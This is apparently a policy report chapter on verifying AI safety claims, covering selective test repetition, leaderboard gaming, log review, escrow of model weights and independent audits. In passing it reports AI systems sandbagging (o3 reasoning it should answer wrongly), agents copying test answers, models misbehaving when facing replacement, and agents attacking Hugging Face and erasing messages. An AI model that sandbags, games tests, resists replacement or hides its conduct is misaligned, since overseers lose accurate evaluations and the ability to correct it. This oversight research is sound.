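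Repeating a safety test makes it more likely that a model will get a high score by chance. A model that refuses 85% of the time has a 26% chance of refusing at least 36 prompts in a batch of 40, and a 78% chance of doing so at least once in five batches. Engineers may repeat a test without meaning to deceive anyone, for example because they suspect a fault in the first batch. The regulator therefore needs to know how many batches they ran and why they ran each one.

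Users of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the more helpful one, and the site turns their votes into a score for each model (*Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, 2025). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that the site let a few favoured developers test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries.

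In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. On the site's chess-style scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. The researchers also entered several versions on the real leaderboard and found that a developer could gain an advantage even when its versions were identical or nearly identical.

The site's operators replied that they invited every developer to submit more models, so it was not unfair if some submitted more than others. This is reasonable for development, because trying ten versions and releasing the best is ordinary engineering, and the best one may really be better. But the published score can include the votes that the developer used to choose that version, so it may partly reflect luck. A fresh round of votes on the chosen version would remove most of that luck.

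The people who ran the tests at least knew how many versions each developer had tested, so a regulator who doubts a published score should ask whoever ran that test how many versions there were.

### When scores and logs disagree

Evaluation scores can overstate or understate a model's skill. Kirgis and colleagues describe web-browsing agents that came across the test's dataset online and copied the answers, and programming agents that found the corrected version of the code they were supposed to repair. The UK AI Security Institute found that it had been underestimating some models because the scoring counted refusals as failures. When Apollo Research, another evaluator, tested OpenAI's o3, the model reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly because too good a result would count against it.

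Sometimes the score is correct but the log shows worrying reasoning. In another run, o3 considered deliberately underperforming and then answered honestly, so its score was the same as if it had never considered underperforming.

To show how much logs can change a result, the team examined a test in which agents serve simulated airline customers under a written policy. It had 50 tasks, and the team looked at 13 models. They found faults in half the tasks:

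- in nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy;
- in eight, the instructions were ambiguous;
- in eight, there was an error in the database or the scoring.

When the team removed these 25 tasks, the average share that agents completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The new figure may be too generous. The search began with tasks that nearly every agent had failed, and the AI systems that helped with it examined only runs marked as failures, so they could find correct answers that had been marked wrong but would miss any errors in the other direction. A verifier should insist on a search for both kinds of error, especially if the developer decides which tasks to drop.

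The logs also showed that simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models had similar scores.

A developer and a regulator could read the same complete logs carefully and honestly and still arrive at different scores. Kirgis and colleagues identified 25 faulty tasks in a set of 50. A team at Amazon had checked the same 50 by hand and found 24 faulty, but the two teams disagreed on nine tasks. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues had identified, but also flagged 12 that the team considered sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and flagged nine that the team considered sound.

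Critics object that the AI models used to read logs also need checking, so log analysis only replaces one checking problem with another. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specified behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task the log records. This reply is convincing for visible actions, such as contacting an outside website, but less convincing for motives that a model might conceal.

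Anthropic's search for incidents shows that even the easier kind of search can be difficult. The company first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and found a fourth incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no other incident of similar severity. The second search is much stronger evidence than the first, but it still depended on Anthropic's own model and the scan recognising signs of internet access.

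### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers also summarize their test results in long documents arguing that a model is safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July, including one used only internally. Its section on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developer did not intend, rests on eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use covertly, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm in most cases. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document.

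METR published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples withheld from the public version. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept its conclusions.

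The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

These judgements are consistent. Good test results are weak evidence that a model is aligned if a misaligned model would have produced much the same results. The reviewers could still conclude that the risk was low, because a misaligned model with limited capabilities can do only limited harm. But that reason becomes weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than the company believes. If they do, a complete and accurate record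 of a model's behaviour in tests could be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

The withheld examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding them, but the public version would still have given readers too favourable an impression of the monitoring, even if every sentence in it was true.

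The reviewers also had no evidence from outside Anthropic's document. In a March review of an earlier Anthropic report, on sabotage risk, METR (2026) had been able to use its own measurements of Claude Opus 4.6. With such measurements, a reviewer can find errors in a developer's account that a close reading of its report would not reveal.

METR's reviews can lead to changes in the reports. In May, METR (2026) published an updated review of a section of Anthropic's February report, to cover revisions it expected Anthropic to make. By November, Anthropic had given METR much wider access, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and extensive other unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's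 early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

Readers of the November findings could check less of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table lets readers see where the gaps are, but a regulator would need the unredacted version to judge the evidence itself.

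### Whether the tested model is the one in use

Developers test models between rounds of post-training, so a test result may come from a version that nobody outside the company ever uses. The fourth of Anthropic's incidents, for instance, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena. That version was tuned to appeal to people, and it ranked second. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. The site's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their policies.

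Two products that use the same trained model can also behave differently. Companies often compress a model's weights to save memory, and compression made the model in the Cambridge experiment with attested audits noticeably less accurate. Filters can fail too. Anthropic disclosed in August that its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Any test with those classifiers working properly would have overstated the protection the company had at the time.

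The simplest way to show whether a developer deployed the model it tested is to put a hash of the tested weights in the evaluation record, so that a regulator can compare it with a hash of the deployed weights. Anyone can make this comparison if the developer publishes its weights. If the developer keeps them on its own servers, the regulator also needs evidence of which weights those servers are running. Attested hardware could supply that evidence.

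A hash can show that two files differ, but not whether the difference matters. Compressing the weights changes the hash, and so does one more step of training. The developer should therefore also keep the tested version and a record of every change made before release, so that the regulator can repeat the test on that version and the released one. The standing instructions and filters are not part of the weights, but they could be kept in a separate settings file with its own hash.

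### Registering tests and opening the logs

Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials that researchers did not register before enrolling patients. An AI developer could similarly register its tests by sending a regulator a short plan before each one it intends to rely on. The plan would give the hash of the weights, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the grounds for excluding a run. The developer would then have to account for every batch it registered, including the four in the payment example that it would prefer to leave out.

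A developer could get around registration by trying the test privately and registering it only once it expected to pass. A regulator can make this harder by holding back some of the questions until the day of the test. Registering every test would be impractical, since engineers run them constantly while building a model. A sensible rule would cover only results that a developer uses to support a public claim or a decision to release a model.

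Examiners would still need the logs to check the scoring. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release them by default with each new model. Some public leaderboards for programming and other computer tasks, including SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, have started to publish theirs. Developers have reasons to be more careful, because logs may reveal trade secrets or private information, and published answers can end up in the training data of later models. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing personal details and letting only independent evaluators read the rest. Those evaluators could also count the transcripts against the registered plan and ask about any that were missing.

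## Escrowed copies of models and logs

Registering a test and opening its logs to evaluators both depend on the logs and the tested model still existing when somebody wants to examine them. A regulator who questions the payment test two years later may find that the developer has replaced the model and deleted the transcripts. Escrow is meant to prevent this by having the developer deposit copies of the model and logs with a third party, the escrow agent, who may release them only under conditions the parties agreed on beforehand.

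A backup differs from an escrowed copy because the developer keeps it for its own use and can delete it. A legal hold is an instruction within a company to stop deleting records that may be relevant to a lawsuit. The company still keeps the records, and the hold usually starts only when a dispute is expected. A hash lodged with a regulator is outside the developer's control from the start, but nobody can reconstruct any of a transcript from it.

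### What an investigator can do with each deposit

The developer in the payment test could deposit a hash, an encrypted copy with the key split among several parties, or a full usable copy.

| Deposit | What an investigator can do two years later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights and transcripts | Check that files the developer produces are the original ones | The developer may no longer have the files |
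| Encrypted copy, divided key | Open the files if enough key-holders agree, even if the developer has deleted its own | Key-holders may refuse or lose their parts |
| Full usable copy | Read all 40 transcripts and run the test again on the same model | Someone may steal the weights from the agent |

The research archive for *ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, shows the limits of storing only a hash of a file. The archive contains 1,689 source files, but for 172 large files, such as checkpoints, it gives only a location and a hash. A reader can check the stored evidence and redo the calculations based on it. To repeat the audited training, they would also need the missing files, the same versions of the model and data, and compatible chips and software.

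A standard method divides the key to an encrypted copy among several people. To let any two of five people open a file, software draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the value of the key, then gives each person one point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point is consistent with every possible key. To require three people, the software replaces the line with a curve that takes three points to determine.

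Requiring more parts to open the file makes theft less likely but increases the risk that lost parts leave it unopenable. Suppose each of five holders has a 5% chance of losing their part and a 5% chance of having it stolen. If opening the file takes all five parts, the chance that a thief gets them all is about three in ten million, but there is a 23% chance that at least one is lost and nobody can open the file. If any three parts are enough, both risks are about 0.1%. These figures assume that losses and thefts are independent across holders, which they might not be if all five used the same cloud company.

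### Proposals for AI

In Shavit's plan for inspecting chips, the developer itself stores the copies of the model's weights. At random moments, the chip's built-in software briefly freezes the chip, copies the chip's share of the weights to the developer's storage and hashes the copy. The chip either keeps the hash in protected memory or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, in which case the chip cannot resume work until the server confirms receipt. An inspector who later finds a hash asks the developer for the matching weights.

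Only the hash is outside the developer's control, so a developer that had deleted the weights could not give them to an inspector. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, which gives developers a reason to keep their files, but no one could examine a deleted model. One chip's share of the weights is also useless without the rest. The developer therefore has to keep the data, settings and checkpoints of every run that might be inspected, including small ones, until the inspector has checked them.

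Shavit's proposal for examining the files would suit escrow well. Both sides would set up a "trusted cluster", a group of chips with no outside connection. The developer would load the files there. The cluster would check them against the hashes and run the agreed tests, and the verifier would learn only the results.

Baker and colleagues consider the data that a verifier needs for re-running training or checking answers to customers. Such data might include medical records or classified intelligence. Besides storing it for only a short period, perhaps days, or letting customers keep their own logs, they suggest that a verifier or developer could:

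- accept small customers' word about their data, without storing it;
- encrypt it in a guarded data centre, or keep it in the customer's own country;
- keep only a random sample, which the verifier chooses from hashes without seeing the data.

None of these options involves an escrow agent. They are designed for routine checks soon after the event, and a storage period of days would be far too short for most investigations. The attorneys general who asked OpenAI to preserve evidence did so three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Logs held by customers would be more useful to an investigator because the developer could not delete them. But Baker and colleagues note that small customers might not notice if the developer answered their questions with a somewhat smaller model than it claimed.

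No regulator is known to run an escrow scheme for AI models or their transcripts. Two American bills from the summer of 2026 would give the government more information by other means. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require certain developers to send reports to the Secretary of Commerce. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. It would also have the Commerce Department license organisations to assess the very largest developers. Incident reports and audits can give the government a good deal of information about a model, but testing whether the model would repeat its behaviour requires the model itself.

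### Promises to keep retired models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it releases, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It gives four reasons: some Claude models misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, some users value particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, and models might have interests of their own. The preserved weights could also help investigators, though Anthropic did not make the promise for that purpose.

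Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants its models to have, repeats the promise with an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights. It adds that Anthropic will try to find a way to preserve them even if the company ceases to exist. This partly answers thezvi's objection, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, that the original promise would end with the company. The same piece suggested arranging for others to take over the copies, which would be close to escrow.

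Anthropic currently keeps the copies and decides who may use them. An outsider cannot tell whether it still has a particular model. A cryptographic test called a proof of retrievability could show this. The keeper of a file answers random challenges that it could answer only if it still had the file. The developer would not have to make another copy, so the test creates less risk of theft than escrow. But someone would have to confirm at the start that the file was the right model, and an investigator would still need the developer's cooperation, or a court's help, to run the test.

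The promise also covers less than an investigator would want. It covers weights, but not test transcripts, the filters around the model or the instructions the model received. It also does not clearly cover versions that Anthropic tested but did not release. One of the four Claude incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and the weights of the released version would be an imperfect substitute for the weights of that early version.

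Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process under these commitments. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to it, and others can request access through the API. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for later models. OpenAI also ended access in stages. It removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that API access was unchanged. While a model remains available this way, an outsider can question it without asking for the weights, but the developer controls the servers and can end the service.

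### Source code, brokers' records and flight recorders

Companies have used software escrow for decades. A business that depends on a supplier's program may ask the supplier to deposit the source code (the version programmers can read and change) with an escrow agent. The contract lists when the business can obtain the code, typically if the supplier goes bankrupt or fails to maintain the program. Some agents also test the deposit by building a working program from it.

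The test would be valuable for AI models, but the release conditions are harder to apply to them. A supplier can hardly deny its own bankruptcy, which is public, but an AI developer under investigation would probably dispute the suspicion that was supposed to trigger the release of its model. The people an AI system harms may also have no contract with the developer, so a law would have to give them or a regulator the right to release that a software customer can negotiate.

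American securities brokers work under a stricter rule, SEC Rule 17a-4, published in the eCFR as *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*. They must keep some records for at least six years and others, including business messages and internal memos, for at least three. The records must be easily accessible for the first two years. An electronic system must either store records in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or log every change and deletion with its time so that the firm can recreate the original. The firm also needs a backup or similar safeguard, and must produce any record immediately when a regulator asks.

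The rule once gave an outsider a role similar to an escrow agent's. A firm that stored its records electronically had to engage a third party, who signed an undertaking to give regulators the information they needed to download the records. The SEC, the US securities regulator, later amended the rule so that one of the firm's own executives can sign instead, if that executive can supply the records. The rule is the best-developed precedent for keeping commercial records, and it no longer requires anyone independent of the firm to have access to them.

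Brokers' records are easier to check than an AI developer's because each trade has a buyer and a seller, and each side's records can expose errors in the other's. A developer testing its own model has no counterparty. Rule 17a-4 also builds on a companion rule that lists the records a broker must create. Without a similar list of which AI tests and agent runs need a transcript, a duty to preserve transcripts would guarantee little.

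Aviation rules come closer to what an AI investigator needs. Under US rules, an airliner's data recorder must keep at least the last 25 hours of operation, so the record exists before anyone knows a flight will go wrong. After an accident, the operator must preserve the recorders until the National Transportation Safety Board takes custody of them or releases them. Investigators can hear the full cockpit voice recording, but the Board may publish only relevant parts of a transcript, not the audio, which gives the crew some privacy.

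The comparison with flight recorders fails mainly on timing. A crash is obvious at once, so 25 hours of recording is normally enough. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack a week after it had ended, by which time a recorder that kept only the last day would have overwritten its record of the attack. Regulators also specify what a flight recorder must measure, whereas AI developers mostly design their own logs.

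### Theft, privacy and cost

Theft is the most serious objection to depositing weights. Shavit warns that once a dangerous model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably and run it on ordinary consumer hardware. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that every policy it studied committed the developer to protecting the weights of more dangerous models against increasingly sophisticated thieves. An escrow agent would have to match that protection, or thieves would steal the weights from the agent instead. The FRONTIER Act would treat unauthorised access to a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, so a break-in at the agent's premises could need reporting.

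Dividing the key protects a deposit in storage but not once someone opens it. Shavit's trusted cluster would protect it during examination too, although nobody has shown that such an arrangement works for the largest models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that a trial combining secure hardware with privacy software kept both the model and the test confidential, but the model was small. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts on giving outsiders access to advanced models and drew up a matrix of the risks of each type of access. A regulator could use a similar approach to decide what to put in escrow. The case for keeping full, usable copies of the most capable models outside the developer's premises is weak until someone demonstrates a secure way to examine them.

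Transcripts of safety tests are safer to deposit first. They contain fewer personal details than user logs, and a thief cannot run them as a model. They may still contain passwords that AI agents found, or information about another company's security weaknesses, so the escrow agent would have to encrypt them. Depositing them could still help investigators considerably. If OpenAI had deposited a copy of its AI agents' messages each night, investigators could have read the ones it erased on 6 July.

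User logs are harder to justify storing, and even a narrow request can involve many people. Some models send each question to a different part of the network depending on which other questions are in the same batch. Baker and colleagues advise verifiers to repeat the whole batch to reproduce one answer exactly. The deposit would then have to include questions from customers who had nothing to do with the investigation.

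Disk space for escrowed copies is cheap. Baker and colleagues use a 2024 price of $90 for a two-terabyte disk, so storing one 810-gigabyte copy of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model costs roughly $36. Checkpoints saved during training can be much larger because they also include information needed to resume the run. A thousand five-terabyte checkpoints would need about $225,000 worth of disks, or roughly 0.2% of the cost of a $100 million training run. Guards, secure buildings and staff who can test the deposits would probably cost more than the disks.

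### Running an old model

Someone who opens a deposit in 2036 will need more than the weights. Baker and colleagues list six reasons why the same model can give different answers to the same question, including random choices in the program, differences in rounding and, very rarely, hardware errors. They think engineers can eliminate each problem with fairly simple methods, but some of these methods require records from the time, such as the starting values of the random-number generators. A useful deposit would therefore include the program that ran the model, its settings and these starting values, along with the model's instructions and filters.

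A provision of Rule 17a-4 addresses a similar problem for brokers, who may generate certain reports on unusual account activity when a regulator asks, instead of storing them. If a software change in the last 18 months prevents a broker from reproducing a report in its original format, it may use the new software but must explain the changes that affected the report. If it cannot reproduce the report at all, it must hand over the parameters it used. An AI developer could likewise keep a list of changes to the software around a model, which would at least help an examiner understand why a rerun differed from the original.

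Readers of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* discussed restarting old models occasionally. One thought that running a model once a month would take negligible computing power, but more work if the necessary software was hard to reinstall. They were concerned with the models' own interests, but an escrow agent would also have reason to restart a model, to check that the deposited copy works. If a restart failed after six months because a file was missing, the engineers who could supply it would probably still be at the company. The agent could not test an encrypted copy without assembling the key, so protecting a deposit better against theft makes it harder to find out that it is useless.

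Even a perfect copy of a model will not let an examiner reproduce every incident. They could repeat the payment test because its payment system is simulated. But a copy of the research model that METR could not question would not be enough to recreate the attack on Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of agents and another company's systems as they were that week. The examiner could put the model in similar situations and see how often it misbehaved, but would have to rely on the transcripts to learn what happened in July.

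### Matching the deposit to the model that ran

A developer might deposit the wrong version, by mistake or on purpose. If the copy is encrypted, the escrow agent may not know whether it contains a model at all. The parties could reduce this risk by checking the copy in a trusted cluster before they encrypt it. They could also compare its hash with the one in an attested audit. The design by Schnabl and colleagues allows this because it ties each score to a hash of the model. A match would show that the deposited model received the score, but not that customers had used that model.

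The timing of the deposit also matters. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a way to check commercial fine-tuning services in which the provider publishes a hash of its base model before signing any fine-tuning contract, so that it cannot tailor the model to deceive a particular client. Similarly, an AI developer that deposited each model on the day of its release would be committed to that copy before anyone had complained. It could still deposit a better-behaved version than the one it released, so someone would have to compare the two.

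Sending the same questions to the deposited model and the public service can help check whether they are the same model. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that such "fingerprinting" techniques may be able to detect significant changes to a model's weights from its answers alone, but says their limits need more rigorous study. Once the service has closed, customers' records could help. If the deposited model exactly reproduces a random selection of old answers, it is very probably the model that gave them. A mismatch may be due to a different model or just different software, which is another reason to deposit the software.

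### Who may open a deposit

Developers have good reason to want a say in when an escrow agent releases their models, because a regulator might leak trade secrets or use an investigation of one incident to search for others. But a developer with a veto could block the regulator from examining them in exactly the cases the deposit is meant for.

Under a three-of-five rule, the developer could hold one part of the key without having a veto, and a regulator could hold another without being able to open the deposit alone. A court, the escrow agent and an independent technical body might hold the rest. The parties would still have to agree on what counts as a good reason to open the deposit. Software escrow contracts list specific events that allow release, while Rule 17a-4 lets regulators ask for any covered record at any time.

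The broker rule's approach seems reasonable for transcripts of safety tests, which a regulator may need quickly and can read without much risk to the public. For weights, a rule that allows access only after one of a few listed events, such as a serious incident or a court order, would be easier to defend. Even then, the key-holders could limit what anyone learns by opening the deposit only inside a trusted cluster and releasing only the test results.

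## Outside examiners and inside witnesses

A court that orders the opening of an escrowed model still needs somebody to examine it. Hashes and attestation help establish whether a record is genuine, but not whether the people examining it are independent. Examiners are independent to the extent that the developer cannot influence what they look at, conclude and publish.

### Five parts of independence

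An examiner may be independent of the developer in one respect but not in another, so a verifier has to check each respect separately.

1. Who pays? An examiner who depends on the developer's fees has a reason not to lose the client.
2. Who sets the scope? A developer that chooses the questions can leave out the ones it fears.
3. Who chooses the data? An examiner can draw a sound conclusion from an unrepresentative set of files and still mislead everybody.
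4. Who may redact? Removing a passage can change what readers believe even if every remaining sentence is true.
5. Who controls future access? Examiners who hope for another invitation next year have a reason to be gentle this year.

Good experimental evidence suggests that such arrangements matter, although it comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. For a random group of factories, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In results published in 2013, these auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it cannot show how much of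 the improvement came from changing who paid.

### METR's 2025 review of OpenAI's open-weight model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, so before the release OpenAI trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. METR reviewed the method behind these experiments and published its account that October.

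| Part of independence | Arrangement in the 2025 review |
|---|---|
| Payment | METR relies mainly on donations and does not charge developers for evaluations |
| Scope | OpenAI set it. Recommendations had to concern dangerous capabilities or extra tests, bear on catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days |
| Data | OpenAI supplied a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of another model, o4-mini |
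| Redaction | METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish |
| Future access | OpenAI decides |

METR therefore did well on the first part and poorly on the other four. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines also allowed recommendations about safeguards, but the final version did not.

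The review was still useful. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. One was to check the biology test ProtocolQA more thoroughly. An earlier version had overstated how well models did, and OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. OpenAI also trained the model on material closer to the test, which made the experiment a better estimate of the worst case. By OpenAI's count, it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table adds up to eight, perhaps because METR counted one urgent recommendation as only partly addressed.

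That recommendation was to publish clear criteria for deciding when a model has "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what they were, how it arrived at them or how it registered them. Unless someone outside the company holds a copy, outsiders cannot confirm that OpenAI set the thresholds before it saw the results.

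OpenAI also asked for one substantial cut, which concerned the same recommendation. In discussing OpenAI's response, METR had compared the published paper with the earlier draft, and OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. METR removed the comparison and states that its conclusions did not change. There is no reason to doubt this, and companies can reasonably want to keep drafts private. But readers lost evidence on the one urgent point that METR thought OpenAI had not settled. They know about the cut only because METR disclosed it in a footnote, with OpenAI's approval.

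### Financial auditing as a precedent

Companies have paid outsiders to check their accounts for well over a century, so financial auditing offers the longest record of what happens when companies pay their own examiners. The best-known failure is the audit of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it for non-audit work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and its staff shredded documents when regulators began to ask questions.

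Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. At companies listed in the United States, a committee of independent directors now hires the auditor, which managers often did before. The auditor may not sell the same client most kinds of consulting, and the lead partner must hand over the role after five years. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors' files.

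The client still pays the auditor, and inspections still find many poor audits. In 2023 the Board concluded that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in about 46% of the audits it inspected. The Board tends to select riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower. Accounts can also be correct even if the auditor did not do enough to check them. Still, the figure suggests that requiring audits is not enough to ensure they are done carefully.

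Wirecard, a German payments company, is a closer parallel to an AI developer that supplies its own logs. Ernst & Young approved its accounts for about ten years. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Asian bank accounts probably did not exist. The *Financial Times* reported that for several years the auditors had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee, without asking the main bank directly. The auditors needed evidence that Wirecard did not control, which they could have obtained by writing to the bank. Rules about fees and consulting would not have prevented this failure.

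An AI auditor often has no outside party that can confirm the developer's records, as a bank can for a financial auditor. Cloud bills, a victim's server logs or hashes filed with a regulator could serve the same purpose, but few of these exist for an internal safety test. AI auditing also lacks the detailed professional standards by which the Board can judge an accountant's work. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, outside evaluators of AI often have limited resources and see little of how developers build their models. Greater independence alone would not make their evaluations more thorough.

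### Assurance levels for AI audits

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is trying to adapt auditing to AI. Its founder, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). AVERI's paper *Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have deep and secure access to private information and would examine the whole organisation, including models that only staff use, information security, and how managers make decisions about safety.

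The paper grades audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels:

- AAL-1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, similar to the best outside evaluations that developers already accept. The paper recommends it as a baseline for all developers of advanced models.
- AAL-2 requires deeper access, and is the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers.
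- AAL-3 gives still greater confidence, with less reliance on the developer's word.
- AAL-4 involves continuous checking designed to withstand deliberate deception. Kahn describes it as strong enough to support an international treaty.

The scale's main benefit is that a developer could no longer use "independently audited" to describe both a two-week review of a draft and a year of unrestricted inspection. METR's 2025 review would barely reach the first level, since it covered only the method of one set of experiments. The highest level depends partly on technology that doesn't exist yet, such as practical ways to prove that a developer has declared all its computing. Because the levels are only a standard, they give an auditor no right to enter a developer's offices unless a law, an insurer or a large customer requires an audit.

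### Audits under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill the House of Representatives received in July 2026, would be such a law in the United States. It would require developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department, in addition to a yearly auditor. The auditor would check only whether the developer follows its own safety framework, while the verifier would judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough.

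Both examiners would have a right to timely access to records, staff and systems, including unredacted material. The developer could restrict copying and note-taking, or require the examiners to work on its premises. Other provisions address the five parts of independence fairly directly:

- The yearly auditor and the developer could have no financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result.
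- A licensed verifier would have to describe any material limit on its scope, its access or the information it received.
- It would send its reports to the government and the developer at the same moment, at least every six months, so the developer could not edit them first.
- It could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

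The last provision gives verifiers a reason to look for problems, which is valuable because the developer would still choose and pay them. Congress's own auditors would also report to it each year on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A developer that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. A year of refusal could cost a company that has just reached the $5 billion threshold up to $365 million per violation, a far stronger deterrent than California's single fine of at most $1 million.

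The bill is still a proposal. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July.

### Investigations after an incident

Unlike scheduled audits, incidents call for investigators who can start at once and concentrate on a single event. METR's July 2026 plan would have independent researchers lead investigations of the worst incidents, or at least review them in depth. According to The Decoder, they could run every model involved, recreate similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for signs of the same misbehaviour earlier on. In a still more thorough inquiry, engineers would remove parts of the training data and see whether the resulting model behaved differently. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, following a narrower one to establish the basic facts.

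In August METR got transcripts and interviews, but could not run the main model or search its training data. The plan contains no remedy if the developer refuses access, because METR is a private non-profit that depends on the developer's consent.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates plane crashes, can issue subpoenas. It neither writes aviation rules nor punishes airlines, so it has no regulatory decisions of its own to defend. Airlines and manufacturers help it establish the facts because they understand the equipment best, but the Board's own staff write the analysis. Under a similar arrangement, OpenAI's engineers would have helped investigate the company's agents, but someone else would have chosen the questions.

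The United States has already tried a weaker version for computer security. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 without subpoena power. The Board still produced a severe report on a 2023 intrusion at Microsoft. Microsoft had published an explanation of the intrusion's likely cause, later told the Board that the explanation was inaccurate, and corrected it publicly only after the Board had asked repeatedly. So a board without legal powers can sometimes get a company to correct its record, but this one relied on Microsoft's cooperation and the department's support. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the Board's members while they were investigating another series of intrusions.

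Congress is now considering a successor. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the proposal in November, after a series of technology outages. For AI incidents, what matters most about any such board is whether it can compel a developer to hand over transcripts. Even a board with subpoena power can obtain only what still exists, and the AI Kill Switch Act would help with that problem. The Act would mainly let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous systems, but it would also require developers to preserve weights and monitoring data for investigators, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

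| Examiner | When the work happens | How the examiner gets records |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor under AVERI's levels | Before and after release | By agreement, unless a law or contract requires the audit |
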